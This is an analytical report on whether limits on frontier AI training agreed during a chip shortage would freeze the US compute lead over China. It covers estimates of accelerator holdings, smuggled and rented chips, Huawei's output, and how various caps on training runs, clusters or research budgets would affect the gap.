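# Would limits on frontier AI training agreed during a chip shortage lock in the leading state's compute advantage?

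## What is the argument that limits agreed in a shortage would lock in the leader?

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the large amounts of arithmetic that such models need. The United States has by far the most of them. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI. Several groups want governments to agree on a training limit, meaning any restriction on how much computing power ("compute") may go into developing new AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would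 restrict the scale of training and stop dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications they already have.

A stop in chip production might make a limit of this sort easier to agree. With no new accelerators arriving, neither government would have to fear that the other was about to buy its way past the agreed level, and inspectors would have a fixed stock to count. The trouble is that a fixed stock suits whoever has most of it. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

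- Premise 1: A shortage stops the supply of new accelerators.
- Premise 2: States that agree on a training limit during the shortage take their existing holdings as the baseline.
- Premise 3: The leading state therefore keeps its share.
- Premise 4: Trailing states foresee this and refuse.

The leading state, today the United States, has the most installed compute, meaning working accelerators already in its possession. The trailing state, today China, is a rival with substantially less. If all four premises hold, a shortage gives the trailing state a new reason to stay out of an agreement just when one seemed achievable.

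Premise 4 is a claim about what a government would choose, and it does not follow from the other three. A state might prefer a frozen second place to an open race that it expects to lose. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, but they also think the United States could bring China to a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. So even they treat China's refusal as dependent on the alternative. One precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons. Most other states joined it, though a few never did.

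People are already debating this question in late 2026, without waiting for a chip shortage. Over the summer more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the letter as the starting point for a set of policy proposals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in the abilities of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Within days a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), raised the question of whether safety rules would build today's lead into the future industrial order. By then AI had reached the top of the agenda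 for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, as the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted, and the two governments have since opened talks on the subject.

### What accelerators are for

Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

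Companies use these chips for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a new model by having a large cluster of chips adjust the model's internal numbers against a huge body of data for weeks or months. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test designs and training methods before committing to a large one. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to power a software agent as it works through a task.

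Serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all draw on the same stock of compute. The economist Li Gan (2026) models AI rivalry this way in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The three shares must add up to one, so a company that cuts one share frees chips for the others. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research rather than on training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A limit that covered only the largest training runs would have left most of that research alone.

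Any chips that a limit frees up remain useful to their owner. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with two invented disclosures by an AI company. Without restraint, research on new capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute. With restraint, it takes 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The effect could be large for a whole country. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and reasons that even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces. A trailing state that looks only at training runs would miss this remaining advantage.

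### FLOP, H100-equivalents and the baseline

The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other AI chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's.

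Take a company with 100,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. Each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so the company has 230,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 manages at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that the cluster trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that it averages 40% of its peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

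230,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while H100-equivalents measure the capacity of the chips doing it, so a cap on FLOP does not cap H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its training thresholds in FLOP and applies its rules to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

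Premise 2 depends on the baseline, meaning the date and the measure an agreement uses to record what each party holds. H100-equivalents come from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Estimates in Epoch AI's collection show that over one recent year the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Two states could therefore disagree in good faith about the ratio between them, each preferring the measure that supports its case.

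Baselines are also hard to set because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate count of use for that reason. If a Chinese company rents accelerators in a third country from an American firm, negotiators must decide whose baseline includes them. Governments would also be reluctant to declare smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. A baseline built from lawful sales would omit those chips and overstate the American lead, while one built from honest declarations would require China to admit to having them.

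### A shortage is not yet a halt

Premise 1 describes something that has not happened. Accelerators are scarce in 2026 in that buyers want more than they can get, but output is rising fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Demand has grown even faster. Jaime Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be outpacing the capacity to produce it by a wide margin.

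The shortage affects some parts of the supply chain more than others. An accelerator needs a logic die (the processor), high-bandwidth memory stacked next to the die to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. In 2025 the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main packaging process, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Factories could have made many more processors than they could finish into accelerators. Electricity is also a constraint, because finished chips can't be used until they are connected to enough power.

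A complete halt would take a much larger shock, such as a war over Taiwan. It is conceivable because production depends on so few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. But a stoppage confined to Taiwan would not by itself shut down Chinese production, because Huawei's chips, roughly 6% of the 2025 total, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

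A baseline for limits is easier to agree on after chip production halts than during a scarcity in which output still grows. If the world's stock of compute also grows 2.5 times a year, a count that is twelve months old records only 40% of what exists, so the parties have good reason to argue over the date. After a halt, a count from any later month gives nearly the same answer, less the chips that have failed. The same halt would probably also make existing holdings last longer, because old chips would stay in service. Epoch AI estimates that the median leading accelerator has dropped out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release. This happened largely because better chips replaced it, and in a halt there would be no better chips.

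### Three claims inside "lock-in"

The claim that an agreement would lock in the leader's advantage may mean that the gap in chip holdings would persist, that the gap in AI capability would persist, or that the agreement, rather than the shortage, would cause a gap to persist. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

If one state has 90 units of compute and another has 10, an agreement that bars both from adding more would keep the ratio at nine to one. A cap on the FLOP in a single training run would not itself fix the ratio, because both states could keep acquiring chips, limited only by the shortage.

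A lead in capability is harder to lock in, because models improve through ideas as well as chips, and ideas spread. Parrack puts the American lead at several years in compute but only a few months in research and development. One reason for the difference is that research gains less than proportionally from extra chips. In Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. Another reason is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to what one laboratory can do. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats concentration as the deciding factor: on 2025 figures, China had enough chips to match the scale of the leading American training runs, about 100,000 GPUs, if it gathered them in one place.

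By contrast, a second Washington think tank, CNAS (2025), expected the capability gap to widen. It argued that a state with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and pull further ahead. This would happen even if chip production halted, since the leader would still have more chips to experiment with. Under an agreement, it would depend on whether the limit covers experiments.

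A pause can make the leader less secure even if the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's model, the trailing state starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the trailing state would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If both states paused while their stocks of compute kept doubling every six months, the capability gap would not change, but a trailing state that broke the agreement after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing. If that growth is set to zero in Gan's equations, as it would be if chip production halted, the catch-up time no longer shrinks. A pause agreed during a complete halt in production would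 therefore preserve the leader's position more fully than the same pause agreed today.

To judge whether the agreement would cause the lock-in, we need to compare it with the same shortage and no agreement. Suppose that production stops for three years, and that one state has 90 units and the other has 10. The ratio will still be about nine to one when production resumes, whether or not they sign anything. If they sign a freeze on holdings that expires at that point, it will have changed almost nothing about who holds what. If the freeze runs for ten years, it is responsible for the lock-in during the last seven, when the trailing state could otherwise have been building. The objection therefore depends heavily on how long the agreement outlasts the shortage, which the four premises leave out.

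A leading state can also lock in its advantage without an agreement. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls on chips more tightly and by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. A trailing state that refused a training limit to avoid being stuck in second place could still be kept there by measures like these.

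## How large is the lead, and what would a shortage do to it?

Published figures imply that the United States has between five and about fourteen times as much compute as China. Researchers agree fairly well on how many accelerators exist, but differ mainly over which ones to count as Chinese. Negotiators setting a baseline would face the same question.

### Counting by location, by owner and by user

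*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of 500 large accelerator clusters from 2019 to 2025. Clusters in the United States have about 75% of the total performance and those in China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025 and adds that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in high-performance computing, now play only a marginal part.

A list like this contains only the clusters that researchers have found. It covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that republishes the data. Missing Chinese clusters are a particular concern. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted the data, it warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left out planned Chinese clusters for lack of information.

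Epoch AI's newer estimate, which draws on customs records and Chinese production, gives China a smaller share than the list of known clusters does, although one might expect a more complete count to give it a larger one. The newer estimate puts China at the 10% quoted at the start and the United States at 72%, a ratio of about one to seven. Timing explains part of the change, because American companies have bought accelerators on a huge scale since May 2025. The list of known clusters may also miss a great many American chips.

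The gap is much wider when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. The ratio is roughly fourteen to one, before counting other American owners such as xAI. Google alone owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, which is a quarter of the world's total and several times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

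The American share is about 70% both by location and by owner, but the match is a coincidence, because the two measures count different chips. A Google data centre in Europe counts as American only by owner. xAI's chips in Tennessee count only by location, because the ownership figure covers just the five hyperscalers.

The remaining method is to look at who uses the chips. The difference between owner and user matters little within the United States. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, so the compute is American either way. The difference matters a good deal for China, because its companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers, including Chinese companies, could commercially rent about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025,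 then subtracts sales to companies with no cloud business, sales to China and the capacity set aside for American AI laboratories.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most detailed attempt to count China's compute by use. The newsletter's analyst added up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and got nearly the same number. The ranges are wide enough that the agreement could be luck, but it is some evidence that the total is not off by a factor of ten.

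The ChinaTalk breakdown also explains most of the disagreement between the other counts. The table below adds one category at a time. It assumes that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and that the United States has 72% of them, or 14.4 million.

| Chips counted as Chinese | Running total, millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 | 6% | 12 to 1 |
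| Plus chips from other Chinese designers | 1.4 | 7% | 11 to 1 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 14% | 5 to 1 |

The top row is close to Epoch AI's count by owner, which covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggling and rentals. With smuggled chips included, the total is close to Epoch AI's 10% by location, and to the lead of about nine to one that Parrack uses. The lead falls by more than half between the first row and the last, even though the chips are in the same places throughout.

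Beijing's preferred row would depend on how the agreement used the baseline. If each side could keep whatever it declared, China would gain from declaring everything, including the rented chips. If the agreement offered compensation in proportion to the gap, China would benefit more from a low count.

### How firm are the smuggled and rented holdings?

The two categories that change the ratio most have the weakest evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of them. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, about 50,000 chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appear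 to be missing from its data centres. Epoch AI then scales the total down for false allegations and up for undetected smuggling.

The alternative is to count resales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Tracing diversions gives a middle estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and counting resales gives about 700,000. Blending the two estimates gives the 660,000 mentioned earlier, roughly what xAI had at the time.

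Most of the uncertainty comes from how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute, smugglers would have supplied most of the compute in China. Trade statistics support the idea that the volumes are large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

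ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is lower, at 452,000. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to the mix of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 shipments were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. Two analysts who agreed on the number of chips smuggled could therefore disagree by a third or more about their total compute.

Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Company filings have revealed some contracts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained the use of more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That customer accounted for 73% of the 2025 revenue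 of Nscale, the British company that runs the Norwegian data centre.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems too pessimistic, because a training run needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers can be on another continent. A reader made much the same objection in the comments on the article and thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

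The more serious weakness of rented compute is that someone else can take it away, as began to happen in autumn 2026. Nvidia set a 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips rose to $2.8 million. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that by late November, with new US rules on chips in force, Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity to American customers instead. If China lost all its overseas rentals, the last row of the table would no longer apply and the lead would rise from five to one back to eight to one, even if no factory stopped production.

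Smuggled chips are more secure for their holder, since the US government cannot easily get them back. They are also rented out inside China, so a count by owner could easily miss who is actually using them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in China, according to documents reported by Bloomberg and described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents.

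### Everyone else

If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, the remaining 18% or so is in other countries. That is nearly twice China's share, though the Norwegian and Malaysian cases suggest that foreign companies own or use a good part of it.

Several of these countries have planned much larger clusters, though some will never be built. Epoch AI's 2025 list of these plans includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help to run. It also includes a Saudi project for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, a one-gigawatt site for Reliance in India, a campus in France with about 500,000 chips and a three-gigawatt proposal in South Korea.

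A freeze during a shortage might be harder for the governments behind such plans to accept than for China. China would enter the agreement with over a million accelerators, while a country that had begun building data centers but not yet received the chips would be held at almost none. The argument about lock-in usually concerns two states, but these other countries would have at least as strong a complaint.

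A comparison of data-centre power makes China look much stronger than any count of chips does. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24, an American lead of only 2.3 to one. It puts the rest of Asia at about 15 and Europe, the Middle East and Africa at 14. These figures are a poor guide to AI compute, because they include data centres that do no AI work and because published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. They do suggest that China is limited by its supply of accelerators, since it could house many more than it has.

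### What China could make by itself

Without an agreement, the effect of a shortage depends on who can still produce chips. The best evidence on Chinese-made chips in use comes from Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs a data centre on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity largely from satellite images, in which moving cooling-tower fans indicate that a building is operating. The first building started in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the campus had reached 81,000 and was drawing 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 early in 2028.

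That is a sizeable site by 2025 standards, when CSIS estimated that about 100,000 GPUs in one place would match the leading American training runs. But the leading sites have since grown, and Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The United States has a similar lead in chip output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. The gap in compute is wider than the gap in units, because the Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip this year, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which first shipped in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of roughly 26 to one. Google's TPUs widen the American lead further. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps to produce them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents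 of TPUs in the third quarter alone, more than double Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Epoch AI breaks the 1.5 million chips down by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply, which suits only some kinds of work.
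- 430,000 use what remains of a foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

Chinese companies built up the stockpile of more than 10 million stacks of memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. Without the stockpile and the smuggling, about 990,000 of the 1.5 million chips would remain. Each does about half the work of an H100, so together they amount to roughly 0.5 million H100-equivalents a year. The chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone amount to closer to 0.1 million.

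The next few years look better for China than this starting point suggests. CXMT, its largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's model projects that it will reach 100,000 a month in 2028. That would be enough for Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, only about 1% of Nvidia's expected output. On optimistic assumptions about the whole Chinese memory industry, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly the total the United States held at the end of 2025.

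Other forecasters expect less from Huawei. Feith, for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, according to which a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's current output.

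The disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is the right measure only for an ordinary year. If production in Taiwan stopped, most of Nvidia's output would stop too, and the important figure would be how much Huawei could add each year to China's existing stock.

Huawei's supply chain is separate from Nvidia's today, but it has relied on foreign suppliers. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The newer 950 relies much more on SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's best process to stay at about half the transistor density of TSMC's through 2030.

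### How quickly installed chips wear out

In a halt, the stock of compute would shrink as chips broke down, but how fast is poorly known. A leading accelerator typically spends 3.9 years in frontier training, but that figure mostly reflects replacement rather than failure. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out. The examples below assume that each side loses 10% of its compute a year, a round number chosen for illustration.

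The exact rate of loss often makes no difference. If both states lose the same proportion of their compute each year and neither adds any, the ratio between them stays the same, whether that proportion is 5% or 20%.

The rates might well differ, though, probably to China's disadvantage. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. The chips China bought legally are also older on average, because it could buy the A100 only until October 2022 and the H800 only until October 2023, while American companies have added most of their compute since then. If the leading state lost 10% a year and the trailing state 20%, a lead of nine to one would grow to nearly thirteen to one in three years.

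Operators could slow the decline by taking parts from broken servers to repair others, or by running their chips less hard. The trailing state would have fewer servers to strip than the leading state, but more reason to strip them.

### Three different shortages

Suppose the leading state has 9 million H100-equivalents and the trailing state has 1 million. Each loses 10% a year, and any new chips arrive at the end of the year. Then:

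stock next year = 0.9 × stock this year + new chips

If all production stops, neither state gets new chips. After three years the leading state has 9 × 0.9³ ≈ 6.56 million and the trailing state has 0.73 million. The ratio is still nine to one, so a freeze on holdings that ended when production resumed would not have left the trailing state worse off.

If production stops only in Taiwan, the leading state can add nothing, but the trailing state can still add 0.3 million a year from its own factories. The trailing state's stock grows from 1 million to 1.2, then 1.38, then 1.54 million. The leading state's stock falls as before, so the lead shrinks to about 4.3 to one. A freeze on holdings would have kept it at nine to one. The freeze therefore takes away a real chance to catch up, since after three years the trailing state would have more than twice as much compute without the freeze as with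 it.

The remaining possibility is that only China's supply stops. For that to happen, the United States and its allies would have to ban chip exports, stop smuggling, and cut off the equipment and materials that Chinese factories still buy abroad. If the leading state then added 3 million H100-equivalents a year, well below the current American rate, it would have 14.7 million after three years, against the trailing state's 0.73 million. The lead would grow to twenty to one, so in this case a freeze on holdings would protect the trailing state.

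| Shortage | Leading state adds each year | Trailing state adds each year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production stops | 0 | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| Only Taiwan's production stops | 0 | 0.3 million | 4.3 to 1 |
| Taiwan's stops, but the leading state has some other supply | 1 million | 0.3 million | 6 to 1 |
| Only China's supply stops | 3 million | 0 | 20 to 1 |

The result for Taiwan depends heavily on the 0.3 million, which is 30% of the trailing state's initial stock. That percentage is probably a little high for the next two years. Nvidia's output alone should take the world's stock past 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If a tenth of that is in China, it will have about 4 million. Huawei's production without foreign memory would then add about 12% of that initial stock each year, and its projected output for 2028 would add 25%. In the same example, those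 rates reduce a nine-to-one lead to 6.2 to one and 4.7 to one, respectively, after three years. So a shortage that began in 2027 would at first help China less than the table suggests, but it would help much more if it lasted until 2030.

The wear rate, by contrast, has only a modest effect on this case, and faster wear favours the side that can still build. With an addition of 0.3 million a year, the lead after three years would be 4.5 to one if both sides lost 5% of their chips annually, and 3.7 to one if they lost 20%.

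The leading state would also probably still have some supply. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors. How many finished accelerators these plants could deliver without Taiwan is uncertain, because TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging. To keep a lead of nine to one, the leading state must add nine chips for every one that its rival adds. If Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents a year, the leading state would need 9 million, or about 40% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

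Access to more memory could speed up China's chip production. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia takes about half of global output. If Taiwan stopped producing processors, those companies would lose much of their market just when Huawei most wanted their memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies could supply, a volume that Epoch AI considers implausible. It would be less implausible if the South Korean companies had large unsold stocks. South Korea's enforcement of export controls might then affect the balance of computing power more than anything the United States did with its remaining chip factories.

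Even so, China would not necessarily welcome the loss of Taiwan's output, because accelerators are a small part of what its economy needs from chipmakers. Epoch AI traced semiconductors through the economy into the goods that contain them, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a supply disruption, including one centred on Taiwan. A shortage that narrowed the gap in AI compute could do China much more damage in cars, phones and machinery. That damage would weaken its negotiating position in ways that a count of accelerators leaves out.

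China's prospects also depend on American decisions, even if nothing happens to Taiwan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with no chip exports to China and no smuggling. If Washington approved sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall below four to one. According to the institute's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), even the existing rule on the older H200 could allow sales of up to a million chips, which would provide more compute than Huawei will make this year.

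These ratios describe purchases in a single year, and holdings change more slowly. If the leading state has 9 million H100-equivalents and the trailing state 1 million, and they then buy 4 million and 1 million, the lead in holdings falls only from nine to one to 6.5 to one, even though purchases were four to one. With Taiwan's production stopped, the trailing state in this example would need a little over twelve years to draw level at 0.3 million a year, or between five and six years at 1 million. A three-year freeze would therefore keep it from narrowing the gap, and a ten-year freeze might keep it from drawing level.

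## Which kinds of training limit preserve the lead?

Instead of freezing holdings, governments could cap the size of a single training run, the size of a cluster, or the amount of compute used for research. Each cap would affect a nine-to-one lead differently.

The table below shows how six limits would affect the same two states, with 9 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, during a complete halt in chip production. Without a limit, each state is assumed to split its compute evenly between research (including training) and deployment (running finished models for users).

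| Limit | Gap in largest run | Gap in research compute | Gap in deployment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on FLOP per run | None if the ceiling is low, up to 9 to 1 if it is high | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Ceiling on cluster size | None if the trailing state can fill one cluster | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Equal research budget (500,000 each) | None | None | 17 to 1 |
| Research budget proportional to holdings (15% each) | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
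| Freeze on holdings | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Full pause | No new runs | No research | 9 to 1 |

A ceiling on FLOP per training run affects only the largest runs. If both states can reach it comfortably, neither can train a bigger model than the other, but the leading state can still do nine runs for every one its rival does.

A cap on cluster size works in much the same way but is looser. With a cap of 100,000 chips, the leading state could fill ninety clusters and the trailing state ten. A developer could still do a bigger training run by keeping its cluster going for longer, reaching about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, or by linking several clusters at some loss of speed.

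An equal research budget removes the gap in research but widens the gap in deployment. The trailing state must use half its chips to fill its quota, while the leading state needs less than 6% of its own. This leaves the leading state with 8.5 million chips for deployment and the trailing state with 500,000.

A proportional budget preserves the lead in full, even though everyone obeys the same percentage. Dean and Larsen propose a cap of this type for AI companies. They estimate that if each company used at most 15% of its compute for research into new capabilities from January 2027, an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) would be delayed by about a year. Applied to the two states, the same cap would allow 1.35 million chips for such research in the leading state and 150,000 in the other. Lifland and colleagues instead suggest minimum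 shares of perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. The remaining 5% would again be nine times larger in the leading state.

Lifland and colleagues also propose an alternative that does not restrict compute. Companies could use AI models to help with AI research only if those models had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American models are six to nine months ahead, so a rule that bound only American companies would leave them doing AI research with models about as good as China's newest. If the rule bound both countries, both would be set back nine months and the gap would remain.

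Under a full pause on training, chips would only run existing models. Lifland and colleagues propose enforcing this by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The trailing state would no longer have to worry about the next American model, but it would face all 9 million American chips running existing ones.

None of the six limits brings the deployment gap below nine to one. To do that, an agreement would have to cap the use of finished models or move chips from one state to the other.

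### How low would a ceiling have to be?

A ceiling on run size equalises the two states only if the trailing state has enough hardware to reach it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, half its peak 8-bit rate. If a cluster averages 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes

10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 29 million chip-days

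Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need 357 days, but it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours. The next table compares Horinger with a site of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2, and a site of 10,000.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 81,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 8.6 hours | 35 minutes |
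| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3.6 days | 5.8 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 36 days | 2.4 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 357 days | 24 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 79 years | 9.8 years | 8 months |

With a ceiling of 10²⁴, training times at the two large sites differ by only hours, which hardly affects which models each state can train. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, the American site could complete about fifteen consecutive runs in the time Horinger needs for one. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might halve these times, but for both sides.

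China could complete larger runs by gathering more chips in one place. CSIS thinks China could possibly keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 GPUs, but expects a single frontier run to need millions of GPUs by 2030. A cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents would finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 96 days, an ordinary length for a large run, but would need more than two and a half years for 10²⁸ FLOP. A ceiling therefore stops equalising run size somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP if China concentrates its chips, and at perhaps a third of 10²⁷ FLOP or less if it relies on sites like Horinger.

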